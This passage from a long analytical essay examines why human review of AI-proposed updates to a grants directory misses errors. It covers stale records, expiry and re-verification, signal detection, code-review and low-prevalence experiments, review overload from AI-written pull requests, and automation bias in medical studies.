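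*Persistence of Provider Directory Inaccuracies After the No Surprises Act* (Haeder and Zhu, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Haeder and Zhu rechecked 1,802 Pennsylvania listings about 540 days after an earlier survey had found them to be wrong, by which time six rounds of verification should have taken place. Insurers had removed 25.0% of the listings and corrected 13.3%, while 40.3% were still wrong and callers could not reach the remaining 21.4%. Excluding the listings that callers could not reach, about half were still wrong. This is not an error rate for whole directories, because every listing in the sample was wrong to begin with. Still, a real check every 90 days would probably have caught an error such as a disconnected phone number within six rounds.

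Results also varied widely between insurers under the same law. One had removed 51.3% of its wrong listings and another only 14.6%. Haeder and Zhu suggest that differences in staffing, resources and administrative capacity may explain the gap. Doctors are also partly at fault. The insurer that complained about unannounced moves requires its providers to report changes within 30 days, and says they don't always do so.

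Promises to regulators haven't reliably fixed the problem either. ProPublica's *Insurer Agrees to Pay Millions for Failing to Fix Errors* reports that the New York insurer EmblemHealth agreed to pay $2.5 million over errors in its listings of mental health providers, after promising to address them in a 2011 settlement. EmblemHealth does not admit the attorney general's findings. It has now agreed to check every listing every 90 days and correct known errors within two business days, which is close to what federal law already required.

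Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the public Medicare programme, were not under the 90-day rule when the federal agency CMS reviewed their directories between 2022 and 2024. National Law Review's *Directories on the Hook* (2026) reports that 44.29% of 18,852 provider locations had at least one inaccuracy. The difference between this figure and the 36% found under the rule doesn't show that the rule reduces errors, because the two audits counted errors differently. From 2028, Medicare Advantage plans will also have to verify most listings every 90 days. They will have to measure the accuracy of a random sample each year and report a score, which CMS will publish from 2029. Requiring the score as well seems better than requiring only verification every 90 days, since an insurer can complete a round of verification on paper without correcting anything.

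### Keeping approved records current

Different remedies address different causes of staleness, and most of them don't require the reviewer to look at every record more often, which would be expensive.

The queue is the easiest to improve. The software can put diffs that involve a deadline or a closed programme at the top, so that a backlog of small wording changes doesn't hold them up. It can also alert readers to a change before anyone has reviewed it. If it compared page text every night, it would detect that the small-grants fund had edited its page, and the directory could then display "source changed since our last check" beside the old deadline. Readers would know to visit the fund's page, and nothing unreviewed would go into the record. The same comparison can send the record back for review, but it needs filtering because pages also change when somebody edits a footer or news item.

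To stop old diffs from overwriting new ones, an approval should apply only to the exact proposal the reviewer saw. GitHub lets software teams enforce this for pull requests, so that an approval lapses if the code changes afterwards. A data pipeline needs two checks when it writes an approved change. It should confirm that the public record still holds the value the diff showed as current, which would block the reviewer from replacing 15 May with 30 April in the example above. It should also confirm that no newer snapshot of the page exists. Without this second check, a reviewer who opened only the older diff could still publish 30 April after the software had collected a snapshot showing 15 May. The simplest design is to cancel every pending diff for a record when a new snapshot arrives and build a new diff from that snapshot.

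Expiry dates limit how long an approved value can stay published without another check. Caches, which keep temporary copies of data, have long worked this way. *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) calls expiry times the de facto mechanism for keeping those copies reasonably fresh. It also argues that expiry times are impractical for applications that need very fresh data, but a grants directory can tolerate a delay of a few hours.

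An operator can use the freshness model to set the expiry date. If every displayed value should have at least a probability p of still being correct, it should expire ln(1/p)/λ days after its snapshot. With p at 80%, a record that changes every 90 days on average expires after 20 days, and one that changes once a year expires after 81. A deadline should instead expire on the day it passes.

Operators also have to decide what happens to an expired record. UnitedHealthcare's *Avoid directory removal* (2024) warns doctors that the insurer may take down their listing until they confirm their details. Removal protects patients from wrong numbers but can hide doctors who are still available. According to TechTarget's *OIG: Medicaid managed care provider directories have inaccuracies*, federal inspectors found that the directories of three large companies already left out 11% to 35% of the maternity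 care providers in their networks. For a directory of grants, a warning label is probably the better default, with removal only after several failed checks.

Another option is to check the value again when somebody uses it. US insurers must answer within one business day if a member phones to ask whether a doctor is in the network. Similarly, the invented directory could fetch the fund's page whenever a reader opens the fund's record, or just before sending a deadline reminder. A further step would be to replace the stored record with a search-augmented model, an LLM that searches the web for the answer each time somebody asks.

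In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with web search. To investigate the failures of the two strongest models, they reran each question with only the pages that contained the answer, then again with the other search results added. The main problem was that a model could answer from the right pages alone but went wrong when conflicting pages were present.

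These were hard questions, some of which experts had refined until leading models consistently failed. Looking up one fund's deadline on its own page should be much easier. The risk grows if the model searches the whole web, where last year's deadline may still appear on a dozen other sites. A directory that doesn't maintain its records becomes one of those sites. Telling the model to trust the newest page isn't safe either, since a site can republish old information under a new date. Hu and colleagues built a second test that included such republished pages, along with recent pages that answer a slightly different question. They found that tests made up mostly of outdated pages substantially underestimate the difficulty.

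They also found that some approved data had gone stale. Of the errors they found in the question sets' reference answers, 86% came from changing facts. In 76% of the errors the answer had changed, and in 10% the source page no longer supported it.

The easiest remedy is to show when a value was last checked, so readers can decide whether to visit the source. The law on provider directories requires printed copies to state that the information was accurate on the publication date and to direct readers to the online version. When AISafety.com announced its schedule, it already displayed a "last updated" date, but in such an unusual place that one reader nearly suggested adding one. The staff moved it to just below each page's title.

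Each record should have its own date, because "last updated" on a whole page may mean only that somebody corrected one entry out of hundreds. That date should show when the source was last read. If a reviewer approves the fund's deadline on 22 January from a snapshot taken on 15 January, the record should show 15 January, because the page may have changed in the following week. If the software fetches the page again on 29 January and finds no change, it can move the date forward without human involvement, provided that it actually read the page.

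None of this helps if the source is out of date, but users may report the error. More than 360 EmblemHealth customers complained about directory errors between 2018 and 2024, so the insurer had plenty of warning. The Department of Labor also suggests that health plans ask whether their contractors review claims data to identify doctors who have left the network. A training directory has no claims data, but a "report a problem" link on each record would let applicants, who are the most likely to notice errors, report them.

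## Why reviewers miss errors in diffs

So far, the reviewer of the invented directory has made no mistakes, but the directory still published wrong values because some errors never reached the reviewer and others arose after approval. The remaining premise, the third, is that a reviewer will notice a wrong value if they see it and have the means to recognise it. In the experiments below, people missed from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the errors in front of them, depending mostly on the type of error.

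### Detection rate and false alarms

Reviewing diffs is like screening luggage or reading mammograms, in that someone has to decide on every item and only a few have anything wrong with them.

| | Proposal is wrong | Proposal is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer flags it | Detection | False alarm |
| Reviewer accepts it | Miss (undercorrection) | Correct acceptance |

The false alarm rate is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer flags, whereas the detection rate covers only wrong proposals. If the reviewer then opens the source page and accepts the flagged proposal, the only loss is time, but if the reviewer rejects or changes it, the false alarm becomes an overcorrection.

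Each diff leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong proposals arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, since a genuine fee increase can look odd and a wrong date can look ordinary. The reviewer objects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Psychologists describe this with signal detection theory, which in its simplest form gives suspicion a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and an average that is d′ higher for wrong proposals than for correct ones. If the reviewer objects above a threshold c, then

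detection rate = Φ(d′ − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−c)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The value of d′ depends on how well the reviewer can tell wrong proposals from correct ones, and c depends on how readily the reviewer objects.

The directory produces about 1,000 diffs a year. Suppose 100 of them are wrong and the reviewer has a d′ of 2.

| Threshold | Wrong proposals caught, out of 100 | Correct proposals flagged, out of 900 |
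| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 93 | 278 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 143 |
| 1.5 | 69 | 60 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 20 |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. A manager who complains about rejected diffs could move the reviewer from the first row to the last, and missed errors could rise from 7 to 50 without anyone noticing.

### An experiment on checking AI-extracted figures

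*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a preprint later published in the Harvard Data Science Review, reports an experiment that closely resembles the directory's approval step. The researchers asked 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports.

Each screen showed a table from a report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, except those from the electricity it buys.) The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The rules for a valid figure, such as that it must cover the whole company, stayed at the bottom of the screen. The researchers wrote the AI's figures themselves to control where the errors fell, but they modelled the errors on mistakes that LLMs had made in the same kind of task.

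Workers caught some types of error far more often than others.

| Error in the emissions figure | Similar error in the directory | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confused digits | A fee of $1,540 instead of $1,450 | 82% |
| Value from the wrong cell (another year or scope) | Last year's closing date | 77% |
| Value that breaks the rules for a valid figure | Last year's total spending listed as the maximum award | 31% |

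A worker can catch the first two by comparing the figure with the table. A figure that breaks a rule does match a number in the table, so the worker has to understand what the number means to catch the error. The same difficulty also causes false alarms. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one accurate figure, because seeing why it was right required knowing two different ways to count emissions from electricity. The experiment used just ten tables, so each of these rates is based on a few tables at most, and the 31% in particular could be quite different with other examples.

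The gap between the error types still affects how to interpret a detection rate. If the directory's errors were split equally among the three types, the reviewer would catch 63% of them at these rates. If the operator then added an automatic check that removed every digit error, the detection rate would fall to 54%, even though the published data would be more accurate.

Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect. These workers flagged fewer figures, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer correct ones, roughly as if they had a higher threshold for marking a figure as incorrect. In a simple comparison they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but the difference did not hold in regression models that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent. The extra typing probably changed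 the kind of mistake people made, with little or no effect on how many they made.

The directory's review screen has the same imbalance, because accepting an award of $250,000 takes one click and restoring $20,000 takes typing. If publishing a wrong award does more harm than wasting a minute on a correct one, the extra effort needed to make a correction makes the outcome worse even when overall accuracy stays the same.

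An accuracy of 66% to 68% is also just 9 to 11 percentage points better than a worker would have done by flagging everything without looking. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven figures, four of which were wrong, so flagging all seven would have scored 57%.

About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. According to Beck and colleagues, attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor. One possible cause is deference to the machine, which the next section covers. But the sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures, which suggests a lower threshold for objecting. That helps when more than half the figures are wrong, but in a directory where one proposal in ten is wrong, it could easily produce more false alarms than detections.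 So I would not conclude that sceptics make better reviewers in general.

Two other changes had no meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus, on top of the basic £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and most workers could not win it, so a better one might still work. They also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether an early impression of the AI would affect how workers judged the remaining seven. It did not, perhaps because workers judged each figure separately, or because three figures were too few to change their expectations.

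Workers did not seem to pause over wrong figures. They spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on screens with a correct one.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions caused any of the mistakes. The workers were also not specialists. A curator who knows what "maximum award" means would presumably catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on it.

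### What a diff leaves out

Beck and colleagues' workers could at least see the whole table. A diff leaves out most of the record, which saves the reviewer a lot of time but hides information that would expose some errors.

Suppose the small-grants fund's record also lists a decision date of 15 April. When the fund moves its deadline from 31 March to 30 April, it moves the decision date as well, but the model picks up only the new deadline. The diff has one row, which is correct, and the reviewer accepts it. The public record now lists a decision date two weeks before applications close. Anyone who read the full record would probably notice this missed change, but the reviewer overlooked it while working on that same record.

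Missing items are even harder to spot. If a new programme's page lists three sizes of award and the model extracts two, both rows of the diff will be accurate, with genuine quotations. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to wonder whether there should be a third row. A quotation can also lose its context, as with the fee that belonged to a different course. Software reviewers have a similar problem. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) write that reviewers often don't know the reasons for a change or how it will affect the program's behaviour, and that understanding this context remains their main challenge.

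Experiments on code review provide the best evidence about omissions, because researchers can plant a defect and count how many people find it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 participants, most of them software developers, a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. The underlying fault in every version was that the program used what a person typed in without checking it.

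In one version, the program pasted typed text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type a command of their own. This is SQL injection, a famous textbook attack. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, and a user could profit from that.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
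| Found it after a warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

A developer can recognise SQL injection from a pattern in the code on the screen, but a missing check for negative numbers leaves no such pattern. To find that error, the reviewer has to realise that the code needs the check and notice that it isn't there.

Reviewers may miss a vulnerability because they are not looking for one or because they cannot recognize it. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection now found it, so they had the knowledge but had been looking for other things. Even with the warning, only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number found it.

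A missing eligibility condition in the directory seems closer to the negative number than to the SQL injection, so I expect reviewers to catch few such omissions when reading a diff. None of these experiments tested this directly.

### Long reviews and late items

A reviewer's attention also varies within a single review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, two of which contained a planted defect. Because one defect might be easier to find than the other, they used two versions of the change, swapping the defective files between first and last position.

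One defect was a missing condition. The program's documentation specified a 10% discount for customers from membership level 2 up, but the code left out level 2. 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found this defect when its file came first, and 18 of 50 (36%) found it when its file came last. The other defect was a missing command, which 52% found when its file came first and 43% found when it came last. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment shows an effect of position only for the missing condition.

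The participants had the first file on their screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, but 73% said that position had not influenced whether they found the missing condition. Their attention dropped over five files of roughly 50 lines each, a short review by most standards.

Data from real projects also show that attention falls, but the consequences are less clear. Fregnan and colleagues also looked at 219,476 pull requests and found that later files received fewer comments, even after they controlled for factors such as the number of lines added. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 multi-file pull requests and found that each extra file was associated with about 8.7% lower odds that any given file received a comment. If that pattern holds throughout, a file in a fifteen-file pull request has about 60% lower odds of receiving a comment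 than a file in a five-file one.

Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure how many bugs reviewers had missed. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix, which they identified from words such as "fix" and "error". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% in position 30. The difference is small, and because the measure flags more than half of all files, it probably counts many ordinary edits as bug fixes. The results for pull request size are also hard to interpret, because pull requests with two or three files and those with more than twenty both had higher rates than those with about ten. I put more weight on the experiment, even though it was much smaller.

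For the directory, this is a reason not to show diffs in alphabetical order, which is GitHub's default for files. A programme whose name begins with W would come near the end of every fortnightly queue and might always get the least careful review.

### When errors are rare

Errors were common in the experiments above, where four of the seven emissions figures were wrong and every code change contained at least one defect. But the directory's reviewer might go through dozens of correct diffs between errors, and people are more likely to miss what they rarely see.

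People miss a larger share of targets when prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, is low. Researchers call this the prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in image searches in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Later studies found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, items in baggage and signs of cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when prevalence is 10% or lower.

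Neither training nor unlimited viewing time removes the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that older research on vigilance used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A diff also stays in view until the reviewer moves on.

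Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence in 60 people and attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Another explanation is that people give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that explanation for searches of changing displays and attributes the misses to the activation threshold instead.

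Some of the effect would remain even in a reviewer who never lost concentration. Suppose a share p of proposals is wrong and a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm. In the model of suspicion above, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/(kp)]/d′

The best threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a suspicious-looking diff is then more likely to be correct. The table below uses the same d′ of 2 and assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

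| Share of proposals that are wrong | Detection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 diffs | False alarms per 1,000 diffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98% | 8 | 280 |
| 10% | 85% | 15 | 155 |
| 1% | 44% | 6 | 16 |

A more accurate AI can therefore lower the detection rate, even with an ideal reviewer. When the share of wrong proposals falls from 50% to 10%, the number of missed errors rises, although the combined harm from missed errors and false alarms still falls because there are far fewer false alarms. At 1%, the published data improve, but the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors.

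The original experiment shows a similar pattern. At 50% prevalence, a 7% miss rate means 35 missed targets per 1,000 images, while at 1% prevalence, a 30% miss rate means only 3. So a better AI will usually lead to better data, but the operator may overestimate how much the reviewer still contributes. An operator who measured an 85% detection rate when one proposal in ten was wrong, and assumes it still applies when one in a hundred is wrong, will expect 1.5 missed errors in the next 1,000 diffs. In the model, there would be nearly four times as many.

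A better model may also make fewer simple mistakes, so most of its remaining mistakes would be ones that depend on understanding a rule. The reviewer would then face errors that are rarer and harder to see.

Applying this research to data review takes some guesswork, because people in these studies all searched images or watched a display, whereas a reviewer compares a proposed value with a sentence. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study did not become less careful after three correct figures in a row. But that task lasted only ten screens, and a reviewer's expectations could well build up over months.

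The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts, which included slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one, which mixed in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, increased detection of the rare targets. It also raised false alarms, which suggests that people had lowered their threshold for reporting a target rather than become better at seeing one. Rewards may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of rare ones, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward. This differs from the result in Beck and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because their bonus depended on overall accuracy rather than on any particular kind of error.

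### When there is too much to review

AI systems can also produce proposals faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

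The company roughly met the target after ten months. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of human reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

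Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives rough counts for every 100 pull requests that the company used to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

By this estimate, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. Most of the additional pull requests went through with a silent approval or no human review, because there was far more to review, not because reviewers had become lazy. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

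It is less clear whether reviewers treat AI-written code differently from other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was less common for pull requests with traceable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it studied received more comments on average than those written by people.

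At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers there don't seem to have given AI-written code lighter review than other code. The volume of work better explains the decline.

The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) declined slightly. Neither measure can establish that the lost review had not mattered.

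The merge rate records what reviewers decided, so it cannot show whether they decided correctly. It would have been high even if they had approved everything without reading it. He and colleagues point out that the approval step itself changes once review becomes lenient or automated.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after approval, but they only include errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo, not those that developers fixed in some other way or that nobody has found yet. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of pull requests rose faster, so the share that were reverted fell. The AI-written code may also have contained fewer errors to begin with. If so, better code could have offset weaker review, keeping the revert rate flat even if reviewers were catching a much smaller share of the errors.

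He and colleagues also checked whether developers opened more bug fixes in the days after an AI-written change, and found no sign that they did. I think they're right to treat all of this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and to say that they can't rule out a slower one.

The software company could let pull requests through without a human reviewer, but the directory publishes nothing until someone approves it. If the directory's diffs tripled and its one reviewer had no more time, either the queue would grow and more records would go stale, or the reviewer would spend less time on each diff and every record would still count as human-reviewed.

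The directory's own statistics might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the reviewer's acceptance rate rises from 92% to 98% of diffs. The model may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. To tell which, the operator would need to know how many wrong proposals were in the queue, for example by planting some errors.

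## Automation bias in people who review AI output

Many of a reviewer's misses are unrelated to AI, since people also overlook missing conditions in their colleagues' code and rare targets in images that no computer has marked. Automation bias can add to these misses when a reviewer notices that a value looks odd but accepts it anyway, assuming the AI is right.

Researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later documented it in people using software that supports medical decisions, according to Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. The experiments below also come from medicine. A radiologist reading a scan alongside an AI suggestion is in roughly the same position as the directory's reviewer, though with far more training and at far higher stakes.

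### Two kinds of error

van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, separates commission errors from omission errors. In a commission error, somebody follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

A cockpit warning system could lead a pilot to make either a commission error or an omission error. The pilot makes a commission error if they shut down an engine because of a false fire warning, even though the temperature gauge reads normal. They make an omission error if a real fault triggers no warning and they miss it because they have stopped reading the gauges.

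In the invented directory, a reviewer who accepted the $250,000 award after reading the sentence about last year's total would be making a commission error. An omission error could occur if the software highlights the fields with the lowest confidence scores and the reviewer checks only those. If the model gives last year's closing date for a fellowship a high score, the date isn't highlighted and the reviewer doesn't check it. An ordinary diff can have the same effect if the reviewer assumes that a field that isn't in the diff must still be correct.

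The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They may overlook the cues that would reveal the error, or they may think the system's judgement is better than their own. Putting the supporting quotation next to the value on the review screen could help with the first problem, but it would help much less when a reviewer reads the quotation and trusts the model anyway.

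### Telling it apart from similar behaviour

Someone watching the reviewer accept the $250,000 award couldn't tell which of several things had happened.

| Behaviour | Why the reviewer accepts the award | What would help to identify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | They don't really read the diff | They would miss the same error in a colleague's entry |
| Anchoring | The first figure they see pulls their own estimate towards it | An arbitrary figure would have a similar pull |
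| Automation bias | They have good reason for doubt but assume the model is right | They would act on the same doubt if they didn't know the figure came from an AI |
| Justified reliance | The page is unclear, and the model has nearly always been right about such pages | The model's record on similar pages supports the decision |

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, which leads reviewers to correct too little. A reviewer with algorithm aversion gives the AI too little weight and overcorrects, for example by rejecting the correct new deadline of 30 April because software found it.

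Few experiments separate all the reasons a reviewer might accept a wrong answer. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Bengio and colleagues cite this as an example of automation bias, but everyone in the experiment saw figures labelled as AI output, so some of the difference could come from a general readiness to accept whatever is on the screen.

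Sánchez describes a better test, which gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be deference to advice in general. If so, a directory that replaced its LLM with a trusted research assistant would have much the same problem.

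*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines automation bias as a propensity to favour suggestions from automated systems. By that definition, a reviewer who sides with a system because it is excellent would count as biased. A narrower definition is giving the output more weight than the evidence supports, but applying it requires some idea of how much weight the output deserves.

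### When it makes sense to side with the AI

Suppose the directory's AI is right on 98% of values, the reviewer's own quick judgement is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. The expected results for 1,000 values are as follows.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 882 | 98 |
| AI wrong | 18 | 2 |

Exactly one of them is right in 116 cases, and in 98 of those, or 84%, it is the AI. If the AI's accuracy is a and the reviewer's is h, its share of these cases is

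a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

which is more than half whenever a is greater than h. A reviewer who knows nothing else about a disagreement should therefore side with whichever of the two is usually more accurate. Always siding with the AI would put 20 wrong values per 1,000 into the directory, and always insisting on their own judgement would put in 100.

This reviewer's deference is rational, but it means that the approval step catches no errors and the published data are the same as they would have been without a reviewer.

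A reviewer who is right 90% of the time is not accurate enough to overrule the AI, but the approval step becomes useful again if the reviewer opens the source whenever they disagree with it. If the source page always settles the question, checking the 116 disagreements removes 18 of the 20 errors. At two minutes a page, the checks take just under four hours, or about 13 minutes for each error removed.

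Human review only works if the reviewer has a judgement of their own. Someone who looks at the proposed value first and asks whether it seems reasonable may never notice that they disagree with it, so some researchers have tried asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer.

It also matters whether the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. If a badly laid-out page misleads both, they will tend to be wrong about the same records. Suppose the reviewer is still right 90% of the time overall, but is also wrong on half of the 20 records the AI got wrong, instead of a tenth. When only one of them is right, it is then the AI 90% of the time, so deferring to the AI looks even more sensible. But the two may give the same wrong answer on up to ten records, and those errors would produce no disagreement.

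Finally, 98% is an average, and the AI may be right only 70% of the time on pages that mention two sums of money, such as a maximum award and a yearly total. If the reviewer is still right 90% of the time on those pages, then when exactly one of them is right, it would be the AI only 21% of the time. Deferring to the AI works well on the other pages, but a reviewer who kept doing it on these out of habit, knowing that they are difficult for the model, would show automation bias in the narrow sense.

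### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers had chosen a suggested category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the supposed product some credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

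| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was correct | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are large, and even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

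It's not clear that this was irrational, because the AI was right about all of the first ten mammograms. After seeing that, a radiologist with no prior opinion of the system could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92% (by Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record). A radiologist who would be right 80% of the time alone should then expect the AI to be right in about 73% of the cases where exactly one of them is, so siding with it would have been reasonable at the start of the test. It became less reasonable as the wrong suggestions accumulated, but unless somebody told the radiologists the answers, they could only learn this by recognising the errors.

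A second experiment tested written advice from a language model, which is closer to what the directory's reviewer sees. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

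The doctors could choose whether to use the advice. Those given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would have been about 28 points.

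*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller simulation with 20 radiology residents. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, and two radiologists checked and edited them. Each case described the findings in words and gave an AI estimate of the cancer risk, with a short interpretation. Every case had one version in which the estimate fitted the radiologists' opinion and another in which it was 33 to 80 percentage points away. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

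| Residents | Right next step with a fitting estimate | Right next step with a misleading estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For malignant cases, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when the estimate fit the case and in 12 of 25 (48%) when it was misleading. The group had only ten residents.

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The early-stage group gave fitting estimates a median of 4 and misleading ones a median of 3. They apparently sensed that the misleading estimates were less credible, so inattention probably doesn't explain all of their mistakes. They may have deferred to the AI or not known enough to settle on a different answer. Even with fitting estimates, they put only 57.3% of the cases in the right BI-RADS group.

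None of these three experiments measured how people would have done without AI, a limitation that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Part of each gap comes from correct advice helping people rather than wrong advice harming them. For example, if the early-stage residents would have scored 60% alone, correct estimates raised their score by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15.

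Other studies do compare people's judgments with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans both ways. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

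### Cancers that the AI did not flag

Omission errors deserve at least as much attention in data review as commission errors, because a diff directs the reviewer towards what the AI has detected. In the most relevant experiment, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements.

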